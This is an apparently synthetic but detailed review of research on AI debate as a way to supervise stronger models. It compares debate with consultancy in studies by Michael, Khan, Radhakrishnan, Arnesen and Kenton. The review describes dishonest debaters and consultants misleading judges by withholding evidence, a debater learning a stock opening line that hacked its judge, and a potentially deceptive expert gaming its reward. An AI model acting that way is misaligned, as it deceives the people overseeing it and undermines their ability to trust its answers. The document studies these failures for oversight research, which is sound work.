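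The dishonest debater relied on that remark. The honest debater quoted the Cubans complaining after their arrest that a fat little Russian had framed them. When the judge asked whether the Russian was Pashkov, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat, and then the sentence in which he leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the right answer.

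In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer, and the judge questioned them for eleven rounds. The judge asked what a dishonest person would cite for the other side, and later demanded the opening and ending of the story. The consultant answered every request politely and even mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans, but never said that someone had framed them. The judge suspected that something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence. The researchers picked these transcripts to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

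Judges did develop countermeasures. They asked consultants to show more of the text on either side of a quotation, to quote from parts of the story not yet mentioned, or to disprove a rival account the judge had made up. Consultants learned in turn to appear cooperative, or to say the text contained no evidence for the other answer.

Michael and colleagues argued that mistakes in debates are easier to fix than those in consultancies. They reasoned that judges can learn to wait another round and honest debaters can learn to use their evidence, while a more skilled consultant would only hide evidence better. But even if every judge who stopped too early had gone on to the right answer, accuracy would have risen only from 84% to about 90%. Training debaters is less certain to help, since practice that improves the honest debater will also improve the dishonest one, as the researchers acknowledged.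 They also tagged only the sessions that went wrong, so honest debaters may have overlooked evidence just as often in debates that they won.

The obfuscated arguments that had defeated OpenAI's physics debates were not a significant problem here, and the researchers tagged only one of the 24 wrong debates as confusing. The task is probably part of the reason, since a few sentences from the story can expose a false account of its plot, but there is no such source for checking a long chain of physical reasoning.

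### GPT-4 and the claim about skill

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage, as judges were right after 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding debate effective with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. The percentages fit that summary, but with so few sessions, the interval for GPT-4's difference runs from debate being 15 points worse than consultancy to 10 points better.

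GPT-4 was a poor debater. Its prompt contained the whole story and two sample sessions, yet it quoted less than half as much per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 and people at 2.5, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well they answered each other's arguments. In GPT-4's debate about *The Cool War*, both sides repeatedly cited the remark about disturbances near the United States as proof of their own answers.

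Michael and colleagues' most important claim for AI safety, based on these results, is that greater skill in arguing raises the judge's accuracy under debate and lowers it under consultancy. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy by 6 points in debates and lowered it by 6 in consultancies. If this pattern held, debate would become more useful as models improved and supervisors needed it more.

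Neither change is statistically significant. The claim requires that the advantage of debate over consultancy be larger with people than with GPT-4, and the data put that difference at about 13 points, with an interval from −4 to 29. Splitting the consultancies by whether the consultant was honest gives a clearer result:

| Consultant | Judge's accuracy, honest consultant | Judge's accuracy, dishonest consultant |
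|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |

The 88% figure is based on the assumption that human consultants defended each answer equally often. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges far better than dishonest GPT-4 consultants did. Under the same assumption for both kinds of consultant, the gap of 27 points has an interval from about 10 to 45 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

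It is less clear whether this reflects skill in general. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and judges found that it often revealed it was defending the wrong answer when they asked it to summarize the story or make the case against its own answer. A model of the same ability without that training might have lied more successfully. Two kinds of debater are also too few to establish a trend. Arnesen and colleagues later tested the claim more directly by training one model to debate and comparing its successive versions.

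Michael (2024) presented the result with human debaters in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, as evidence for using debate once models argue well enough for it to matter, but cautioned that the result came from a single domain.

### Why the result differed from 2022

The new design departed from the two earlier New York studies in almost every respect.

| Feature | Single-turn study, 2022 | Two-turn study, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
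|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's view of the passage | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one reply per side | Until the judge stops |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | After every round |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The 19 participants |
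| Comparison | Passage, with or without snippets | Passage and snippets | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues attributed their success mainly to three of these changes: the hidden passage, the open-ended exchange and the judge's questions. They did not test any of them separately, but their data are relevant to each.

Hiding the passage made help more valuable. The judges of 2022 could search the passage themselves, whereas a judge in 2023 who ignored the debaters could only guess. But consultancy also raised accuracy from 50% to 74% under the same conditions, so the hidden passage explains why judges gained from either kind of help but does not by itself explain why they gained more from debate. Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy might shrink if judges could search the passage, because they might then find what a dishonest consultant was leaving out.

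The argument for open-ended exchanges is more about incentives than length. A debater who may always face another reply has a reason not to lie at any point, whereas one with a single reply left can lie in it safely. This is plausible, but the average human debate lasted only 2.7 rounds, not much longer than the two-turn format of Parrish and colleagues. GPT-4's debates lasted 3.8 rounds and did no better than its consultancies, so extra rounds are not enough unless the debaters can use them. Six of the 24 wrong verdicts came after a single round. That would support the argument if single-round debates were rare among the correct verdicts, but the researchers did not report how many correct verdicts came that early.

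The researchers ran pilot debates in which the judge could not ask questions. Debaters repeated themselves because they could not tell whether they had refuted a point, and honest debaters agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how clear their case was. The researchers did not report accuracy for these pilots. Questions may well have improved the arguments compared with those of 2022, but they do not explain debate's lead over consultancy, because judges could question consultants too.

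The researchers did not include debating experience among their three explanations. No experiment gave the freelance writers of 2022 and the competitive debaters the same task, so nobody knows how much this experience contributed. The judges also differed. The online workers in the single-turn study typically decided in about a minute, while the 2023 participants practised for months, saw the correct answer after every session and met to discuss their mistakes. Accuracy varied widely between judges in 2023, so this difference could matter as much as any the researchers named.

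The studies may not conflict, because they made different comparisons. In the 2022 study, judges who saw no arguments still saw snippets chosen by two opposing writers, and adding the arguments did not help. In the 2023 study, judges who saw no debate heard from only one side. Both results would follow if judges benefit from evidence selected by two opponents but gain little from what the opponents say about it. The 2023 data fit this reading fairly well. Debates led to better verdicts with less quotation, and over half of the judges' mistakes in consultancies were due to evidence that a dishonest consultant had withheld and an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

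The researchers could not separate the two effects because they had no judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, or both sides' cases without the rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues later tested the second condition, called double consultancy, with language models and found that it closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate.

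## Model debates over a hidden passage

In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported a clear advantage on the same kind of question, with language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. They also found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, a requirement for debate to work as a training method. Two other groups trained models to debate over hidden passages and found smaller gains. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. The reasons for the gains matter more, because they determine whether similar gains should be expected on other tasks.

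### How the debates ran

Khan and colleagues used five models as debaters: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral. Each debate had three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer a new argument until the next round, and each could first plan in a private scratchpad. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so a judge read at most 900 words from the experts in either case.

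The team set strict word limits because model judges favoured longer arguments, even worse ones. The judges also tended to favour answers in a particular position, so the team showed them every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap and was more than 98% confident both times.

A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labelled each one "verified" if its words appeared there and "unverified" if they did not. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations, although model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too. The program could not determine whether a quotation supported the debater's answer, or whether the next sentence of the story contradicted it.

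In the static format, human judges read a finished transcript and gave a verdict. For static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. In the interactive format, the human judges could ask their own questions between rounds. The team hired and trained 30 people, then kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. The team did not select judges by accuracy, because that would have required knowing the right answers, which a real supervisor would not know.

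### Accuracy with and without a debate

For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters and consultants, and chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments at every turn.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not tested |

The human judges' 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The comparison between consultancy and debate is more reliable, because the same people judged both on the same 47 questions. Debate's 10-point lead is as large as the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters. If about half of the 953 human judgements came from each protocol and all were independent, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 5 to 15 points. Khan and colleagues reported p-values of 0.001 for the static format and 0.048 for the interactive one.

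Debate's lead over consultancy was much larger with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, mainly because consultants persuaded it so easily. Debate also beat consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions, with every model judge the team tried.

Human judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions, and model judges did worse when a model questioned the debaters. Michael and colleagues had named the judge's questions as one reason for their success in 2023, but these results suggest that debate can work without questions, at least when the debaters write for a fixed number of rounds.

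Human judges were also somewhat underconfident after debates, whereas the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had been overconfident. In static debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Pooling the verdicts of six judges, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debates from 88% to as much as 98%.

Michael told Quanta Magazine that the team had made the models good enough at debating for results to appear. But better debating may not fully explain the change since 2023. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used GPT-4 without selecting the most persuasive arguments. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 models, human judges were right after 86% to 92% of static debates, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. The new questions, prompts and judges may therefore have mattered as much as the improved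 debaters. Chance may also have contributed, because Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 result was imprecise enough to be just compatible with a 10-point advantage for debate.

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, an undated student project by Fleming, reran the original team's code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection of arguments. The judge was right 40% of the time without help, 82.5% after a debate, 75% after an interactive debate and 85% with the story. Fleming reports an average of 57.5% for consultancy, but the same table lists 97.5% with a truthful consultant and 32.5% with a lying one, which average 65%. With 40 questions, the margin of error for the debate score alone is about 12 points either way. The project shows only that the published code gives broadly similar results when someone else runs it.

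### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether better debaters would help judges or mislead them. They created debaters of different strengths without training any, by spending more computation on each argument. Best-of-N worked as follows:

1. The debater writes N arguments for its assigned answer.
2. The program checks the quotations in each.
3. A scorer, GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, reads each argument next to a placeholder in which the opponent merely claims to be right.
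4. The probability that the scorer gives to the debater's answer becomes the argument's score.
5. The argument with the highest score goes into the debate.

In one published example, two candidate arguments both claimed that a narrator did not see a suspected con man as a hero. The scorer gave that answer a probability of 99.98% after reading the first argument and 95% after reading the second, so the first would be selected. The scorer has no access to the correct answer, so it favors whichever argument persuades it more, as a judge's verdict would in training.

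In critique-and-refinement, the debater writes an argument, and a critic model with access to the story writes several short critiques of it, which might point out a repeated quotation or a misquoted line. A scorer picks the most helpful critique, and the debater uses it to revise the argument. This made debaters more persuasive than they were unaided, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls. With GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from best-of-N levelled off after 16 samples.

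The team then rated 20 debaters, made from four of the models with different amounts of best-of-N and critique. Each debater played four others on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Every pair argued each question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend. From the win rates the team calculated Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of

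1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

of their debates. The team set Claude 2.1 without any selection at 0. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across the model judges, which corresponds to winning 69% of its debates against that version of Claude.

### Whether persuasion favours the truth

This kind of rating measures only persuasion, so the team also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Models persuaded the judge more often when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the better debaters. Finally, every debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Three different model judges were each more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

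This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but only for models trained with human feedback, which rewards honesty. These models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A debater who concedes reveals the right answer to the judge, so debate looks more effective than it is. Khan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing tempting wrong answers, giving both sides the same instructions and rewriting their prompts, but they acknowledged that debate might fail with models that are more willing to deceive.

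The trend also depended on which model selected the arguments. In the main experiment, the same model scored the arguments and judged the debate. When GPT-4-Base scored them instead, accuracy was lower and less closely linked to debating skill. Arnesen and colleagues pointed out that even in the original results, the direction of the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters, those based on GPT-4.

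The evidence is thinner for human judges. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters with people as judges: Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). People judged less accurately with either of them than they had with GPT-4 models. But the two gave very similar results, even though their ratings differed by 139 points and Claude's differed from the best GPT-4-Turbo debater's by only 62. Apparently, the arguments that persuade a model judge don't always persuade people.

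### Persuasive consultants and credulous judges

With consultants, by contrast, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. As N increased, the judge believed consultants more often, and most of the increase came from those defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues suggested that models trained on human feedback already argue well for correct answers, so selecting persuasive arguments mainly improves their case for wrong ones.

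Part of this decline is arithmetic. Let c be the share of truthful consultants that the judge believes and d the share of lying ones. Each kind appears half of the time, so

win rate = (c + d) / 2

accuracy = (c + 1 − d) / 2

Combining the two gives accuracy = c + 0.5 − win rate. Since c is at most 1, accuracy is at most 1.5 minus the win rate. A consultant who convinces the judge 90% of the time limits the judge to 60% accuracy, whether or not its methods are honest. Debate has no such limit, because one of the two copies of the model always wins, so the win rate is always 50%.

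Arnesen and colleagues reported that the GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of all consultants defend a wrong answer, so a judge who kept that in mind would agree far less often. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that an agreeable judge supervises a single adviser poorly. It is weaker evidence that more skilled consultants would mislead a careful judge more often.

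### Training debaters and the judge together at Anthropic

Best-of-N is only a stand-in for training, because it leaves the model unchanged. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) described an early attempt at training with models based on Claude 2.

Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan reduced the debate to one opening statement per side. Neither debater saw the other's statement, though each could anticipate likely objections. The judge read both statements, with their checked quotations, and gave each answer a numerical score, called a logit. The argument for answer A received the reward

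logit(A) − logit(B)

and the argument for answer B received the same number with the opposite sign. A single model wrote both arguments and learned from both rewards. Radhakrishnan initially added a reward from a general model of human preferences but later found it unnecessary.

On some of the 1,586 training questions, the judge saw the correct answer after reading the arguments and used it to adjust its later predictions. A "blind" judge had the same training but saw only the questions and answer options. The table shows both judges' accuracy on 500 other questions, with the main judge's figures averaged over debaters of different strengths.

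| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The gain of 4.6 points came from training the judge. Training the debaters made them more persuasive, but their Elo ratings were not strongly linked to the judge's accuracy. The experiment therefore did not show that practice at winning debates makes debaters more informative.

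The blind judge also did surprisingly well, scoring about 67%, while the unaided GPT-4-Turbo in the later study scored 48%. The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference. One of Radhakrishnan's published transcripts is about an article on how an American president might conceal an affair, a topic on which general knowledge helps a judge who has not seen the text. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction and kept only questions that most hurried readers had got wrong.

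An early version of the experiment, in which Radhakrishnan trained only the debater, produced a simple case of judge hacking. The debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by saying that the other answer might look right at first glance but that a closer reading favoured its own. This opening swayed the judge regardless of the story. Training the judge as well removed the problem, but it required questions with known answers, and a supervisor doesn't have answers to the questions debate is meant to help with. Radhakrishnan proposed training the judge on tasks with known answers, then freezing it and testing whether its skill carried over to new tasks.

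### Training debaters by self-play at New York University

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to report that training models to win debates made a judge more accurate. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, that could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate the human and GPT-4 debates from the two earlier studies, then trained it further by having it debate itself.

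The debates had two turns, with both sides writing simultaneously. To find out which speeches worked, the researchers had the model write two alternative speeches for one side at each turn and continued the debate from each, so every debate had four endings. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side across all the endings that followed the speech.

The researchers then used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that compares two outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Standard DPO records only which output won. Their version also used the size of the difference. If two speeches earn rewards r₁ and r₂, the model should prefer the first with probability

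P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and γ was 7 for debate. For example, if the judge ends up 80% confident on average after the first speech and 60% after the second, P is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. The model's own preference is

σ(β[log(p(1)/p₀(1)) − log(p(2)/p₀(2))])

where p is the probability it now gives to a speech, p₀ is the probability it gave at the start, and β was 0.5. Training moves this value towards P. To reach 0.80 in the example, the first speech must become about 16 times likelier, relative to the second, than it was at the start.

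In each of two rounds of training, the researchers collected 7,512 such comparisons on 1,252 questions. The final model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. When the two debated each other, the final model won 82.5% of the time.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before retraining, it agreed 72% of the time with consultants that had not yet been trained for the role, and its stated probabilities were badly overconfident. The researchers therefore trained it to reproduce the verdicts of the human judges in the two earlier studies. Its training data included no debates by the new models, and the debaters' rewards did not depend on the correct answers.

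On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debaters than with the initial ones. Arnesen and colleagues reported a p-value below one in a million. With one verdict per question, even 17 corrected mistakes and no new ones would give a p-value of about 0.00002, so the calculation must have used more data. Extra debates about the same stories make the estimate for those stories more precise, but are less informative about other stories. The gain is probably real but small. The debaters were much weaker models than the judge, and their only advantage was having read the story.

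Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing. The judge believed the initial consultants 36% of the time and the final ones about half the time, but its accuracy showed no trend. The decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found disappeared once the judge stopped agreeing so readily, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. The final debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the initial ones. The final consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that change was barely significant, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Consultants seem to have learned partly what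 worked on the original judge, while training against an opponent seems to have pushed debaters towards arguments that worked more widely. This is the best evidence in these studies that competition itself improves what a model learns.

### Supplying evidence and helping a judge reason

A debater can help a judge who has not read the passage by quoting the right line. In one story in Radhakrishnan's transcripts, a man named Dan directs a character called Blote to a building that is supposedly a time-machine factory, and the judge must decide whether they arrive there or at a prison. The honest debater quoted Dan's remark, "This is where they do time", and the description of their machine passing through a barred door. If the judge trusts the quotation, the debater has supplied the missing fact and hardly needs to argue or help the judge reason. In this case the checker had labelled the quotation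 unverified, but Radhakrishnan's program was strict and did so even for harmless copying errors.

Several results suggest that most of the benefit in these experiments came from finding evidence. Khan and colleagues compared debaters who could only quote, debaters who could only argue, and debaters who could do both, as was usual. In both debate and consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotations alone and least accurately with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore lowered accuracy, because the dishonest side could then explain the evidence away. Parrish and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind with human judges in 2022.

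In a survey during the pilots, 13 of the 16 human judges who replied said they too based their decisions mostly on quotations. The team also read every case in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer and noted the causes, often more than one per case. In 67% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

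This could also explain the link between persuasion and accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that stronger versions of each model used more verified quotations, and Arnesen's debaters quoted more as they improved. If debaters become more persuasive by finding better evidence, and the story contains more good evidence for the right answer, then more persuasive debaters will help the judge. The link might not appear in tasks where persuasion depends on something else, such as making a faulty calculation look plausible.

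The different forms of consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues tested make it possible to estimate what the exchange itself contributed:

| Condition | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, on separate occasions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

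These figures are averages over all versions of the models. Of the 9 points between single consultancy and debate, 7 remain when neither model replies to the other. The other 2 points do not measure the effect of rebuttal alone, because the researchers had trained the consultants to argue alone and the debaters to face an opponent. A second turn also failed to raise accuracy, so the researchers concluded that either the models were not refuting each other properly or the judge was not benefiting from their refutations. Stronger debaters might refute each other better, so the result does not show that rebuttal is useless.

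Finding evidence is still valuable. A supervisor often has no time to read a whole codebase or a thousand pages of documents, and a system that is hiding something will not point it out. An opponent has a reason to find and quote it. But this helps only if both sides can quote the source and there is a reliable way to check the quotations.

### When the judge can read the passage

GPT-4-Turbo was 92.5% accurate with the full story, 17 points higher than after a debate, so debate would have been a poor substitute for reading if the judge could see the text. Hiding the passage models cases where reading it is impossible or impractical, and the experiment cannot show whether debate would help a judge who had read it.

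Giving the judge partial access to the hidden passage may even make it less accurate. In an informal experiment from 2026, Llama models debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could put a few factual questions to another model that had the full description. The larger judge was wrong 1.9% of the time with no questions and 9.4% with two. Sometimes the checking model wrongly rejected a true statement, and sometimes the judge confirmed an irrelevant claim and gave too much credit to the debater who made it. The result deserves little weight because a model generated all 106 questions, some of the added errors came from a faulty checker, and the experiment did not measure how accurate the judge was without a debate.

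Khan and colleagues also tried debate without hidden information before settling on stories, and reported the results in an appendix. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, on which it was already more than 70% accurate. Debate did worse than asking GPT-4 directly on all of them except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The comparison was demanding, because for each benchmark the team compared debate with the best result from several ways of prompting GPT-4 directly. But in a second test, with GPT-4 debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as judge, debate also failed to improve on Claude 2's own answers to general-knowledge questions.

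With the models of 2023, the team found that debate helped only when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. They gave several possible reasons. A judge who knows the subject can ignore the debate. Claude 2 may have been too weak to weigh the arguments. On graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4 was less than 40% accurate, the debaters seemed to lack the knowledge to argue persuasively. And when a question has a clear answer, as in mathematics, models often conceded rather than defend a falsehood. The team expected trained debaters or stronger models to do better on harder questions.

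## Model debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

Khan and colleagues had found that debate did not help with questions the judge could read in full, but in most of those trials the judge was the same model as the debaters. In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger test that included weaker judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but it reliably beat direct answering only when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. The value of the result against consultancy depends on whether assigned consultancy is a fair comparison, which researchers had already begun to dispute.

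### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues turned nine existing datasets into questions with two possible answers.

| Task | What the judge must decide | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
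| GPQA | The same kind of science question | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college questions in many subjects | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA | Which of two programs solves a school mathematics problem | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logical reasoning is valid | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing |

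One mathematics problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The two options are short Python programs. The team had a model write 32 programs for each problem, then picked one that gave the known answer and one that did not. For the logic task, they made the false option by negating statements in a correct chain of reasoning. For most multiple-choice datasets, they paired the right answer with a random wrong one. A random wrong answer is usually easier to reject than the most plausible one, so selecting at random probably helped judges who worked alone.

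Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, played the debaters and consultants in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the only one that could judge the image questions. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn, and both debaters wrote at the same time. At each turn a debater wrote four arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the most persuasive. Consultants defended each answer in a separate session, and the judge could question them between rounds.

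In one published consultancy, the consultant had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and the player. The consultant eventually named a program, Handtalk, but gave no opponent or source, and then made a vaguer claim about the 1990s. The judge noticed the evasion and chose the correct date, 2016. The judge was as capable as the consultant, and may already have known the answer.

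The team used 128 questions per task, for a total of 384 questions with a hidden passage, 640 text questions without one, and 128 image questions. They compared conditions with a paired permutation test, which swaps the two conditions' results at random for each question. The test repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data show a difference as large as the real one.

### Debate compared with consultancy and direct answering

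Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with assigned consultancy on all three types of task: hidden passages, text problems that the judge could read in full, and images. Whether debate also beat direct answering depended on the type of task and on the judge.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, hidden passage | Debate against direct answering, whole problem visible (text) |
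|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments after a debate did not differ significantly from those it made alone (p = 0.11). The paper is inconsistent about consultancy on this task. Its main text reports that consultancy was significantly worse than the other conditions, but its appendix lists images as the exception to the clear differences between debate and consultancy.

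When a question came with a passage, every judge did best by reading it. Even Gemma 7B did better with the full text than with a debate about it between two stronger models. A supervisor who can read the source should therefore do so, as Khan and colleagues' results had already suggested.

Kenton and colleagues gave little weight to the top and bottom rows for the visible text problems. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn because the debaters were no more capable than it was. The two judges in between are closest to a supervisor facing a somewhat stronger system, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. The benefit for GPT-3.5 is also uncertain. With 640 questions, a p-value of 0.037 corresponds to a gain of no more than about 6 points. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below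 0.05 among four judges about a fifth of the time.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate always led to more accuracy in the DeepMind study, which is true only of the comparison with assigned consultancy. Kenton told the magazine that he expected debate to win on most tasks because the judge sees both sides of the argument. This is a good reason to expect debate to beat consultancy, where the judge sees one side, but a weaker reason to expect it to beat direct answering, where the judge has no false argument to resist.

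### Why judges gained so little

The team examined 24 debates that the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly, 12 from the logic task and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had not acted on it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the honest debater had used poor quotations in most of the misjudged debates. A more capable debater can choose better quotations, but may not be able to help a judge that cannot follow a correct objection.

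The TruthfulQA mistakes had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the false answer. Two resulted from poor debating by the honest side, two from an inattentive judge and one from a logical error. The last could not be decided without outside information. The sample is small and comes from a judge as strong as the debaters, so weaker judges may have failed for other reasons.

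Kenton and colleagues also suspected that training had prepared the judges badly. Developers tune language models to answer questions and often choose tuning methods by their effect on question-answering tests, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. If this explanation is right, practice at judging should help, and the team proposed training judges. Arnesen and colleagues did train their judge, but all their debates were about passages hidden from it.

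Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either lowered their accuracy or made no significant difference. The team hypothesized that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning then relies on it and disregards better arguments from the debaters.

### Rounds, best-of-N and stronger debaters

Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. In a one-round debate, neither debater has read the other's argument, so there is no rebuttal. Debate therefore probably beats consultancy mostly because the judge gets a case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues' results with double consultancy also suggested this. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later study of code and logic problems, also found that removing the rebuttal rounds hardly changed verdicts.

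Selecting the best of four arguments did not substantially improve accuracy over using the first one written. Khan and colleagues had a model score each argument separately, but Kenton and colleagues could not get the probabilities needed for this from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they had it compare the four arguments directly. Selection seemed to make the debaters more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues considered this a mildly negative sign for training on debate, because best-of-N selection is meant to imitate training. They drew the same conclusion from the result on rounds, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

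Other changes had little effect, including giving the judge six worked examples and letting one debater reply to the other within a round. Judges favoured answers in a particular position, more so in debates than in the other conditions. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough and that they didn't need to show every debate twice. These null results don't exclude small effects, because the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 5 points on the 640 visible text questions, or somewhat less when the comparison is paired.

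To measure the effect of debater strength, the team compared Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with and without best-of-4. They sampled 512 pairings for one-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro and calculated Elo ratings. Their formula divides rating differences by 500, while Khan and colleagues divide by 400, so a 100-point lead means winning 61% of debates in this study and 64% in Khan and colleagues'.

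All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. When the passage was hidden from judges, they were more accurate with debaters who had higher persuasiveness ratings, and higher-rated debaters gained slightly more from defending the correct answer. When judges could read the whole problem, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. The difference may arise because judges depend more on debaters when only the debaters can see the evidence. The results support Khan and colleagues' link between persuasion and accuracy, but only weakly outside reading tasks. The ratings may be biased, since the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because they preferred arguments from their own family of models.

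### Letting the consultant choose

Debate's most consistent success in this study was against a consultant who defended the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this probably made consultancy a weak baseline. A few months earlier, Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, had urged researchers to compare debate with a consultant who chooses which answer to defend. He described it as a way of training an expert model that might want to deceive its supervisor:

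1. The expert picks one of two answers.
2. It writes the most convincing justification it can.
3. A non-expert reads the justification and states how likely the answer is to be correct. The expert's reward is this probability.

After training, the user asks the expert for its choice and accepts it without consulting a judge. The reward is meant to make honesty the best strategy whenever the truth is easier to defend. Let c be the chance that the non-expert believes the best case for the true answer, and d the chance that it believes the best case for the false one. If c is greater than d and the expert knows both, it earns more reward by choosing the truth, whatever it would prefer to say. If the two are equal, lying doesn't reduce its reward, so a hostile expert can choose the false answer every time. Random assignment would be right half of the time in that case, which is better than always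 being wrong but no better than chance.

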